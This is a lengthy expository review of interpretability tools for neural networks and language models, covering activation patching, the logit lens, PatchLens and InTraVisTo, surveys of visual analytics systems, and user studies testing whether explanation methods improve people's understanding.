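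The third prompt doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so information about it could have reached the answer only through the copied state. In this prompt, that one state was enough to change the prediction.

The prompts determine what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find where a model handles the landmark, or with its Italian translation to find where the model handles the language. Neither pair can show how the model works out that the answer should be a place, because that step is the same in both runs.

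A patch can also move the output only part of the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the general measure:

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run)

M can be any number calculated from the output. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference. Logits are the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities, and the difference here is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose the Colosseum prompt gives "Rome" a logit of 14 and "Paris" a logit of 9, and the patch changes these to 11 and 13. The difference goes from 5 to −2, so the effect is 7.

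Equal changes in the logit difference can look very unequal when expressed as probabilities. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only options, raising the difference from −1 to 1 would raise the probability of "Rome" from 27% to 73%, but raising the difference from 5 to 7 would add less than one percentage point. The logit difference can also be misleading. A patch that merely damaged the model might lower the score for "Rome" from 14 to 9 and leave "Paris" at 9. The effect would be 5 even though the score for "Paris" had not risen, so checking both scores separately is useful.

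### Reading a state with the logit lens

Before moving a state, a user needs some idea of what it contains. In the largest version of GPT-2, each state is a list of 1,600 numbers. PatchLens translates states into words with the logit lens, a method that a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. A model normally converts only its last layer's states into scores for the tokens in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, as if the model had to answer immediately:

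probabilities = softmax(W × norm(state))

Here "norm" rescales the state, and W has a row of numbers for each token. A token's score is found by multiplying its row by the rescaled state, number by number, and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose a state has only two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with the rows (2, 1) for "Paris", (1, 2) for "France" and (−1, 1) for "Rome". If we skip the rescaling, the lens gives these results:

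| State | Paris: score / probability | France: score / probability | Rome: score / probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (1, 2) | 4 / 0.27 | 5 / 0.72 | 1 / 0.01 |
| Last layer: (3, 1) | 7 / 0.88 | 5 / 0.12 | −2 / 0.00 |

At the middle layer "France" is ahead, but the later layers add (2, −1) to the state and "Paris" overtakes it.

In GPT-2, *interpreting GPT* found that the earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then improved. But after the words "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", an earlier guess was "million" and the model's final prediction was a comma.

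The method probably works because each layer adds to the running total instead of replacing it, so a given number tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer. A model could do the same calculations but scramble the numbers at each layer, in which case the lens would show nonsense even though the information was still there.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier research in which the logit lens was unreliable in early layers and failed completely on two families of models, BLOOM and OPT. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens decoded middle layers with 5–8% accuracy, compared with 30–36% for a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. However, the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer too early. The newer Jacobian lens instead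 uses the average effect that small changes to a state have on the output.

Lincroft and colleagues use the original logit lens because the others have to be fitted to each model. The original also uses only a calculation the model already performs, so there is less to explain to beginners.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

The logit lens can reveal information that has no effect on the answer. In the three-unit network from the previous section, the input can be read from Unit A, but patching that unit alone would not change the answer.

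A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. *interpreting GPT* gave GPT-2 a text that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top guess only in the very last layers. Until then, the model must have kept some record of the word in a form that the lens didn't translate as "plasma" at that position.

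In the Eiffel Tower example, the layer-20 state at "Tower" has "France" as its top token and "Paris" as its third. This suggests that the state contains information about where the tower is, and the patch shows that the state can change the answer. Lincroft and colleagues say a successful patch also establishes that the output depended on the tokens the user read in the cell. That seems too strong, because the drag moves the entire state and the lens translates only part of it, so an untranslated part could have changed the answer to "Paris".

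### The grid, the click and the drag

PatchLens shows each prompt as a grid with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the top token from the logit lens, with darker shading for a higher probability. Each row shows how the prediction after that token develops from layer to layer. Large models have too many layers to fit on the screen (Llama-3.1-405B has 126), so users can collapse some of them.

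Clicking a cell opens a ranked list of tokens and highlights the earlier positions and layers that could have influenced that cell. To patch a state, the user drags its cell from the source grid to the same layer of the target grid. A third grid then shows the patched run in the same format as the original runs, so the user can follow the change to the final prediction. The inserted state is blue, states that changed as a result are purple, and states the patch did not reach are pink.

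The models run on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared research service, so users don't need powerful computers. Guided activities provide pairs of prompts that the designers have already tested, plus hints that get more specific on request.

### InTraVisTo: inserting a chosen word

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, had earlier presented a similar grid in which users could change a state without programming. A second display, a flow diagram, estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the next. But InTraVisTo doesn't copy a state from another run. The user picks a token from the vocabulary, and the tool inserts that token's embedding:

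new state = old state + (old state · old token) × (new token − old token)

The dot product in the first brackets measures how much of the old token's direction is in the state. The tool removes that amount and adds the same amount of the new token's direction. If the state is (3, 1), the old token's direction is (1, 0) and the new token's is (0, 1), the dot product is 3 and the new state is (0, 4).

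Brunello and colleagues demonstrate this by asking Mistral 7B, an open language model, to reverse the number 13843234. The right answer is 43234831, but the model wrote 43234381, with the 8 and the last 3 swapped. The display showed an 8 in what one of the later layers added to the running total, but the model then wrote a 3. When the researchers replaced the 3 with an 8 inside the network, the model wrote 432348313, which is the correct answer followed by an extra 3.

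Brunello and colleagues suspect that the extra digit appeared because the network had not produced the inserted embedding at that layer. PatchLens reduces this problem by copying a state the model produced at the same layer, though it still puts that state next to words it was not computed from. The digit test is also weak evidence about the original mistake, because a strong enough push towards 5 might have made the model write a 5 even if it had not nearly chosen 5 before. InTraVisTo's injection is closer to steering, and Brunello and colleagues say they did not build it around formal causal analysis. They report no user study.

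### What a single patch can and cannot establish

PatchLens lets users replace only one state per run. Some early testers wanted to patch several places at once, but Lincroft and colleagues refused because they thought this would make the experiment harder to understand. If a patch succeeds, users can conclude that replacing that one state was enough to change the answer for that pair of prompts. The same information may also be stored elsewhere, and another landmark may depend on a different layer or token.

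The state copied at layer 20 includes everything the earlier layers added, so a successful patch there doesn't show that layer 20 itself computed the tower's location. In the extreme case, copying the last layer's state at the last token always produces the source prompt's answer, because the model calculates its prediction from that state alone.

A patch that does nothing is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a network in which component C produces "Paris" using information about the Eiffel Tower from components A and B. In one version, C needs this information from both components, and in the other it needs it from only one. We can copy A or B from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, or do the reverse.

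| | One Eiffel Tower state copied into the Colosseum run | One Colosseum state copied into the Eiffel Tower run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | "Paris" disappears |
| C needs either A or B | "Paris" appears | No effect |

The first direction tests whether a state is sufficient to produce the answer, and the second tests whether it is necessary. A PatchLens user can run both tests by swapping the prompts, but cannot copy A and B together. Real models contain backups that resemble the second version. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of the effect of a disabled one. A test of necessity can therefore make an important component look minor.

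Researchers can use a null result to plan the next experiment, but Lincroft and colleagues point out that to a beginner it looks the same as a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool.

### Sweeping over layers, positions and prompts

Researchers usually start by repeating the patch at every layer and token, then average the results over many prompts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this for 1,000 factual statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name instead of using a second prompt. The noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one state at a time from the run without noise.

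Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of GPT-2 XL recovered an average of 8.7 points, almost half of what had been lost. States near the end of the network at the last token of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because they are so close to the output. Researchers could not have told from a single successful patch whether the pattern in the middle layers was general or specific to the Space Needle.

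A sweep can also show information moving from one token to another. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) studied how a language model decides whether to use an external tool or reply in text. The patches that made the model call a tool were at the verb of the request in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24, patching the last token restored the tool call in every prompt held back for testing.

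Doing this by hand would be impractical, because with 126 layers and a ten-token prompt, patching each cell once would take 1,260 drags for a single pair of prompts. Researchers instead use code libraries such as TransformerLens, though *eDIF* (2025) notes that this and several similar libraries require them to run the model on their own computers. NDIF accepts experiments written in code and runs them remotely.

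Even automated sweeps are slow on large models, so researchers sometimes use an approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the gradient of M by the difference between the activations in the two runs. According to Barez and colleagues, one version scores every connection between components with only two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. Like HotFlip's estimates for word swaps, these scores assume that the output changes linearly, so they can miss components that work only in combination.

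A sweep of single patches has the same weakness as PatchLens when C needs both A and B. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching many components at once to confirm an explanation. If a small group of components produces an answer, replacing everything outside that group should leave the answer intact. They also advise using a wide range of prompts, because the result applies only to the kinds of prompts tested.

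### From a workshop to a trial with 61 people

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students used the logit lens in a programming notebook, and nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One gave the model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" ranked highly in several layers before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to tell whether this reflected a general pattern. Several participants wanted to test whether the model used what they had found, so PatchLens includes patching.

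Ten philosophy students from a later group tried the first full version for two hours. Nine completed a standard usability questionnaire, and their average score was 51.9 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. The students had trouble navigating the tool without help, so Lincroft and colleagues moved more of the instructions into it. They also fixed a bug that made prompts ending in a space give misleading results.

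The final study randomly assigned people without formal training in AI to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular website that teaches how language models are built. Transformer Explainer runs a small GPT-2 model and lets users change the prompt, but not the model's internal states. The analysis included 32 PatchLens users and 29 Transformer Explainer users.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
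|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

Transformer Explainer users scored 1.22 questions higher on knowledge than PatchLens users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 questions higher to 0.34 lower. The interval includes zero, but this doesn't show that the tools taught equally well, because the study could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more. The results do make a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely.

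One test question and the exclusion of some participants may have affected the gap. The question used the term "weights", which appears in Transformer Explainer but not in PatchLens's guided activities. Without it, the difference falls to 0.91 out of 12. Keeping that question but adding back six people whom Lincroft and colleagues had excluded, mostly for altering their answers to pass the screening, reduces the difference to 0.54 out of 13. Participants took the test only after using the tools, so their scores don't measure how much they learned. The questions covered topics that both tools could teach, such as how a chatbot writes one token at a time. None covered what a patch shows, so the scores also don't measure whether people understood patching, the experiment that makes PatchLens distinctive.

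The difference in prompt writing is much clearer. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. However, each PatchLens activity invited users to write their own prompt, while Transformer Explainer opened with a working example that nine people never changed. Many of the new prompts also kept the form of an example and changed its content. The tutorial gave "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", and one person replaced the colour with a kind of pet. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kinds of questions to ask. This seems plausible, but the study didn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the invitation to write. The counts also cover only prompts, so they don't show how many people completed a patch successfully.

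PatchLens users reported lower mental demand, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009) that would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four measures of user experience. PatchLens also scored better on the other three measures, but those differences were not clear. Its usability score was 59.1, still below the benchmark.

About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. One person spent a long time on dragging and did not think it had worked. Unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge troubled 45% of Transformer Explainer users but about 10% of PatchLens users. PatchLens's tutorial uses hardly any technical vocabulary beyond "token" and "next-token prediction", so the lower mental demand of PatchLens may come from plainer language rather than from letting users change a model's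 internal states.

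## What surveys of the field have counted and how they classify these tools

PatchLens, DECE and the What-If Tool all let people change something and see the result, but most visual tools for deep networks don't. Of the 67 interactive systems that La Rosa and colleagues reviewed in 2023, 37 only let the user look. That proportion depends on which tools a survey includes, and surveys of this field differ widely in what they include.

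### From teaching websites to algorithms without a screen

Hohman and colleagues organise their 2018 survey around six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. "Interactive experimentation" is one of six answers to "how", alongside line charts and scatter plots. In one example, a user draws a digit and watches the activations spread through a network. In another, TensorFlow Playground, the user changes the number of layers in a very small network and trains it in a web browser. The survey puts algorithms that score the pixels of an image under a separate heading and treats them briefly because the researchers who develop them rarely add interaction.

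Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, survey the algorithms, with or without an interface. They list 14 methods: seven for images, three for game-playing agents, two for video, one for text and one for program code. They describe only the text method, NLIZE, as a visual analytics environment. Most of the others, including occlusion and LIME, produce a map of important regions. They see deciding what to perturb as the main difficulty, because the number of combinations grows so fast. If a photograph is divided into twelve cells, covering one cell at a time takes twelve runs, but testing every combination of covered and uncovered cells takes 4,096.

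A 2022 review by Alicioglu and Sun covers only work that uses visual analytics, but includes any kind of machine learning model. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* that the review sorts papers by visual approach and by purpose, such as selecting features or understanding a model's architecture. La Rosa and colleagues used the review as a starting point for finding papers, then restricted their survey to deep learning.

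La Rosa and colleagues searched for five months and found 196 papers, of which they kept 67. They included a system only if it let the user interact with the data or the model, had been built for a deep network or tested on one, and helped explain what the network had learned, how it reached a prediction or which parts of the input mattered most. These rules excluded static pictures, tools that only monitor accuracy, and general-purpose tools that nobody had tried on a deep network. They also left out teaching tools based on simplified simulations.

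The last exclusion removes TensorFlow Playground, the digit-drawing tool and Adversarial Playground, in which the user adjusts the strength of an attack on an image classifier. Hohman and colleagues give all three as examples of interactive experimentation, so the 2023 survey probably undercounts tools for running experiments. But it also excludes static pictures and accuracy monitors, which don't let the user change anything, so it is hard to say what proportion of visual tools in general allow changes.

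### The 2023 counts

| Feature | Systems, out of 67 |
|---|---|
| User can only look | 37 |
| User can change the input | 20 |
| User can change the model | 10 |
| Offers counterfactuals | 8 |
| Uses counterfactuals as its main explanation | 1 |
| Has a quantitative user study | 5 |
| Has public source code | 23 |

The first three rows count each system once, under the most extensive change it lets the user make. La Rosa and colleagues also sort the systems into five kinds of explanation, and a system can belong to several of these. Feature attribution is by far the most common, with 40 systems. Twenty-two systems show what neurons or layers have learned to recognise, but none of these lets the user change the network's internals. GAN Dissection had combined the two in 2018 by letting users find the units that draw trees and then switch them off.

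Of the eight systems, only DECE is built mainly around counterfactuals, and the other seven offer them as an extra feature. RECAST, for example, helps people make a comment less toxic. When the user points at a word, it lists replacements and shows how each would change a classifier's toxicity score. Four systems, including the What-If Tool, pick counterfactuals from existing data, while RECAST, DECE and one other generate them.

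All five quantitative user studies tested systems for feature attribution or learned features, so none tested a counterfactual system. In another 24 papers, the only evaluation was a scenario that the designers had worked through themselves.

Researchers had published only a paper for 42 of the systems, and a paper and a demonstration but no code for two more. Three members of the survey team tried to use the code for the remaining 23 and found 19 of them easy to run and their results easy to reproduce. They rated the What-If Tool and explAIner the easiest to extend. DECE is not on the survey's list of systems with public code.

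La Rosa and colleagues call for more what-if analysis, with changes to both inputs and internals, and for more tools that help users verify ideas as well as explore. They found only six systems that supported verification, compared with 30 that let the user change something. A slider alone doesn't help users keep track of a hypothesis or choose the next test. They also want more tools for people with little knowledge of deep learning, who were the intended users of only ten systems.

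Gathani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 134 papers on what-if analysis. They found that most existing systems support a single step, such as changing a value and reading the result, although users tend to build each question on the last answer. About 49% of the papers involved changing inputs, 19% involved changing a model's parameters, and 17% involved searching for inputs that meet a goal, a category that includes counterfactuals. These percentages can't show how common what-if analysis is among visual tools, because they searched for papers that mentioned it. They also accepted any predictive model, including climate simulations, and 68% of the papers used tabular data.

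### How far tools lag behind models

La Rosa and colleagues also measured the time between a model's publication and that of a visual tool that explains it. The median gap was four years, and the middle half ran from two to six years. For transformers, the networks behind today's language models, the median was two years. BertViz had the shortest gap, appearing in 2019, the same year as GPT-2, one of the models it displays. At the other extreme, two tools from 2020 explained a 23-year-old type of recurrent network, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

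These gaps include later tools, not just the first for each type of network. A tool for recurrent networks published in 2020 adds a gap of 23 years, even though Hohman and colleagues had already described two such tools in 2018. The gap for transformers is short partly because they date from 2017, so no tool in the survey could have come much more than five years after them.

The explanation methods in these tools were also often old. Only five systems included popular methods such as LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps. One likely reason is that few specialists in explanation methods helped build the systems. Of the papers' 234 authors, 170 came from visual analytics, and only 23 had published at least two papers on explainable AI.

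### Where perturbation belongs

La Rosa and colleagues treat perturbation as a way to compute explanations, like gradients or attention weights. They classify the result as feature attribution or as a counterfactual, depending on the question it answers. This classification helps people choose a tool, but it doesn't show how common perturbation is, because the counts don't separate the 40 attribution systems into those that compute their scores by perturbation and those that use gradients.

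*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classifies perturbation as a counterfactual method. Its scheme comes from the "ladder of causation", which separates observing an association, intervening to change something, and imagining how things could have been different. The counterfactual group contains any method that changes the input and examines the output, from small edits to the use of generated images.

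This obscures the difference between trying a change and finding one that alters the outcome. Raising the refused loan applicant's income by one thousand pounds would fit Wan and colleagues' definition, but La Rosa and colleagues would not call it a counterfactual, because the lender still refuses the loan.

Wan and colleagues' "intervention" group is also narrower than its definition. The definition covers methods that manipulate internal representations or training objectives, which should include switching off a unit in a trained network, but most of the examples change how a network is built or trained. One method trains each filter to respond to a single part of an object, and another makes the network predict named concepts before it chooses a class. The group includes few tools like SemanticLens.

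Interventions and counterfactuals are hard to separate for a network, because a user can run the same photograph with and without a grey patch. Adding the patch is an intervention, and it also shows what the network would have output if the patch had been there. Wan and colleagues use both descriptions, and call the removal of pixels a causal intervention when they discuss how to evaluate heat maps.

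Gathani and colleagues avoid the problem by separating changes that the user makes from searches that the system runs. But this puts very different experiments in the same category. Covering a dog's face in a photo and cutting a product's price by 10% both count as "input sensitivity", although only the first leaves a gap to fill.

| Survey | Covering part of a photograph | Finding a counterfactual | Changing a trained network's internals |
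|---|---|---|---|
| Hohman and colleagues | Attribution algorithm | No category | No category |
| Ivanovs and colleagues | Input attribution | No category | Only in NLIZE |
| La Rosa and colleagues | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Depends on the explanation |
| Gathani and colleagues | Input sensitivity | Goal seek | Model parameter sensitivity |
| Wan and colleagues | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Intervention |

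The same label can mean different things in different surveys. Wan and colleagues call occlusion "passive" because it leaves the network's design and weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues call perturbation "active" because it disturbs the model's normal behaviour to reveal more about it. La Rosa and colleagues use "passive" for tools in which the user can't edit anything. Counts of "passive" tools therefore can't be meaningfully added across the three surveys.

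### Tools for language models

Recent surveys on language models do not repeat the 2023 counts. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies language models as a way to work with charts, not as something to explain. *Visualizing LLMs* (2024) is closer to the subject but is only a brief overview. It looks for papers that present visualization systems and covers prompts, explanations and models that combine several kinds of data. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) surveys methods for finding and changing a language model's internal components, with or without an interface. It criticises earlier reviews for treating this research mainly as observation, much as La Rosa and colleagues wanted visual tools to go beyond exploration.

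A newer count by Wu and colleagues covers machine learning models in general. They analysed 331 figures from 128 papers presented at a leading visualization conference between 2010 and 2024. Most figures showed a model's results, and few showed how it worked. Papers about how models work had attracted a disproportionate share of citations but had become less common in recent years. The researchers used language models for most of the classification. When tested on papers the researchers had coded by hand, the language models scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect, at labelling which part of a machine learning model a figure showed. Some labels will be wrong, but errors at that rate are unlikely to have produced the overall pattern.

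The decline is less obvious in tools published since 2024. SemanticLens and ConceptViz describe what a component responds to and let the user turn that component up or down, a combination missing from the 22 learned-feature systems in the 2023 survey. Brunello and colleagues' InTraVisTo and the later PatchLens let people change a language model's internal states without programming. The gap has narrowed, but it is unclear by how much because nobody has counted the tools that still let people only inspect a model, not change it.

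Users still get little help in deciding what to change. *DECODE* (2026) points out that tools like ConceptViz start from a concept or a prompt, so they suit people who already have something specific to investigate, but they are poorly suited to finding failures that nobody suspects. Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each of a model's components, covers far more but offers little guidance on which of its thousands of pages to open.

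The delay between models and tools may also have shortened. ConceptViz (2025) was demonstrated on Gemma 2, a model from 2024, and the main example in PatchLens (2026) uses Llama 3.1, also from 2024. These gaps of one and two years are well below the overall median of four years, but not clearly shorter than the two years for transformers.

Counterfactual search has advanced less. LIT's HotFlip generator dates from 2020, and users of LLM Analyzer, ConceptViz, InTraVisTo and PatchLens choose the changes themselves.

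The exclusion of teaching tools has become harder to apply. *AnimatedLLM* (2026) classifies Transformer Explainer as a tool for researchers and other knowledgeable audiences, but the PatchLens trial tested it on beginners. Transformer Explainer and PatchLens both run real language models, so neither is clearly a simplified simulation. A new survey that excluded such tools would miss some of the few tools that researchers have tested in a controlled comparison.

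## Whether people who use these tools understand the model better

Researchers seldom check whether these methods help anyone. The 2023 survey found no quantitative user study of a counterfactual system. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any user testing.

The existing studies measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like a tool, whether they feel that they understand the model, whether they correctly predict what it will do with a new input, and whether they make better decisions with its help. A loan officer might enjoy dragging the income slider and feel sure that an income of 50 is enough for approval, then wrongly predict approval for someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 25, whose z is −0.25. Even an officer who could predict every answer would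 make poor decisions by following a model that is bad at telling who will repay.

### Predicting the model's answer to a changed input

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two versions of a prediction test. In the forward version, people study examples of a model's answers with explanations, then predict its answers to new inputs without explanations. In the counterfactual version, they see an input, the model's answer and an explanation of that answer, then predict the model's answer after a particular change to the input.

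The counterfactual version of the test suits these methods because it measures the knowledge they are meant to provide. An applicant who hears that an income of 50 would have secured the loan knows the model's decision for only one changed application. Asking about other changes, such as an income of 45 with a debt of 16, shows whether the applicant has learned anything beyond that example. The test also works for what-if tools, as long as the questions use changes the person hasn't already tried.

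People can do well at predicting a model's answers without understanding the model. If a model refuses 80% of applicants, someone who always answers "refuse" is right 80% of the time. If the model is usually correct, people can ignore it and judge for themselves who will repay. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model answers, and chose changes to the inputs so that half of them flipped the model's answer.

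Thirty-two undergraduates took part, some of them twice, and gave 2,166 responses. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. The students predicted the networks' outputs first without explanations, then with the help of one of five methods. The methods were LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the network's answer; a prototype method, which shows a similar known case; a decision-boundary method, which changes the input step by step until the answer flips; and a combination of these four.

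| Method | Change in forward test | Change in counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The changes are in percentage points, from starting averages of about 70% in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test. Only the 9.5-point change is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of data, LIME's gain of 11.3 points on the census records was also significant. In total, two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

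The study was too small to show that the other methods don't work. For the decision-boundary method, the closest to a counterfactual search, the 95% confidence interval in the counterfactual test runs from about −9 to +14 points. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gains could come from seeing the same questions twice.

One test item shows how an explanation can be correct but unhelpful. The network rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive rating very likely. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, the network rated the review negative. Anchor's rule applies only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it couldn't help people predict the new rating. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers to this item were right after people had seen the explanations.

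Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings might be weakly related to understanding, but they can't replace a test of it.

The forward test also depends on memory. Some students found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples once they could no longer see them. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) mixes the training examples with the test questions to reduce this problem.

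### Counterfactuals against plain causes

Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to predict whether a simulated app would classify someone as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five facts: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the stomach is full. Participants made 40 predictions and saw the right answer after each one, then made 40 more with no feedback.

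Three randomly assigned groups received different feedback. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group would read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group would read only that he was over the limit.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
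| Satisfaction, from 8 to 40 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust, from 8 to 40 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but by fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. The causal group did not differ clearly from either. The counterfactual group reported much higher satisfaction and trust than the causal group. Judged by these ratings alone, counterfactual explanations would have seemed far better than causal ones, but their advantage in prediction was small and uncertain. Two follow-up experiments, with 136 and 211 people, supported the same conclusions.

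The counterfactual group's small gain over the control group may have come from effectively seeing twice as many examples, since the sentence about John reveals the app's answer for 3 units as well as for 4. Testing whether the "if" wording matters would require another group that saw both cases as plain facts.

All three groups got better with practice at questions about gender and stomach fullness, but not at questions about units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues think this may be because the last three have more possible values. The cases included 60 different drinking times but only two genders. This could be a problem for tools like DECE, whose advice often consists of numbers such as exam scores.

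### Letting people choose the changes

Participants in that experiment read counterfactuals chosen for them. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested what happens when people make their own. They recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks. In two of the tasks, people used criminal defendants' records to predict either who would violate the terms of their pretrial release or who would reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

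Some participants saw the model's answer with the important features highlighted. Others could also change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see how the model's answer changed. A control group had no help. Everyone then made 20 decisions.

In the two court tasks, no group was significantly more accurate than any other. For the biographies, seeing the model's answers helped, but being able to edit the text had no detectable further benefit. Editing also did not make people less likely to follow the model when it was wrong. In the court tasks, though, people with the interactive version were more likely to say the assistance was useful.

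This is good evidence that the editing tools didn't improve decisions. It is much weaker evidence about understanding, because the court models weren't accurate enough to be worth following closely. In the release task, the model was right about 68.4% of the defendants who resembled its training data, compared with 60.9% for people without help. For younger defendants, a group missing from its training data, the model was right 55.0% of the time and people 55.9%. Even someone who understood the model perfectly would have gained little by copying it on those cases. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the model's output for changed records, so their results don't show whether the sliders taught people how it worked.

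Liu and colleagues asked participants which features had most influenced their own decisions. In the release task, participants who had used the interactive version more often named age and type of offence, and less often prior convictions. In the reoffending task, they more often named race and sex. Liu and colleagues worry that what-if editing reinforces existing biases. That is possible, although race was one of the three features most closely related to reoffending in that dataset, and the answers don't show which features people had tried changing.

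### Professionals who settle for a plausible answer

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 professional data scientists explore a model of the same 1994 census data that the What-If Tool tutorial uses. Each participant had one of two popular explanation tools, which rank the features and plot how the prediction varies with each one. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions that pointed towards those faults.

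Researchers in one study changed the age of 10% of the high earners in a dataset to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Four of the 11 participants identified the problem. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, and some did so even when the explanations were deliberate nonsense. More experienced respondents did this less.

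Everyone in the observed group used a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools helped or hindered them. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added that comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. One group had no explanation tool, two had static charts, and two had interactive dashboards, one of which was the What-If Tool. People with static charts spent a fifth as long on the task as the group without a tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate.

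The questions resembled asking what small change would reverse a model's prediction that a particular Titanic passenger would survive. Having five family members on board instead of three would reverse it. Raising the passenger's age from 37 to 70 sounds plausible, because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it isn't enough for this passenger, who travelled first class.

A What-If Tool user could rule out the wrong answer in seconds by typing in the new age. The researchers expected the interactive tools to encourage such checks, but people who used them also settled for plausible wrong answers, put in more mental effort and rated the tools as less usable. This is the most direct evidence here that people won't necessarily run an experiment just because a tool makes it easy. However, the study didn't test what-if editing on its own, because each dashboard combined it with many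 other charts and controls. In an exploratory analysis, accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence, more scepticism and lower usability ratings, which is another reason not to judge a tool by how much people like it.

### Beginners and language models

Recent controlled studies have tested people who want to learn how AI works. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 605 people to an interactive tutorial, a PDF of the same material, or no tutorial. Each person had one of four topics. In the language model tutorial, users could hide a word in a sentence and see how the model's predictions for it changed as they edited the surrounding words.

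Scores on the language model topic fell from the first test to the second in every condition, including the one without a tutorial. The second test used new questions, which may have been harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp than topics such as fairness, but that doesn't explain why people who had no tutorial also did worse. People who used the interactive language model tutorial still rated their own AI literacy higher afterward (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56).

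On another topic, how datasets shape AI decisions, the interactive group's average score rose from 53% to 67%. The group without a tutorial also improved, from 46% to 58%, so the interactive group's rise alone is not evidence that the tutorial worked. Across all the topics, after adjusting for scores on the first test, the interactive group did not do significantly better than either of the other groups. On questions about topics it hadn't studied, it did better than the group without a tutorial but not better than the PDF readers.

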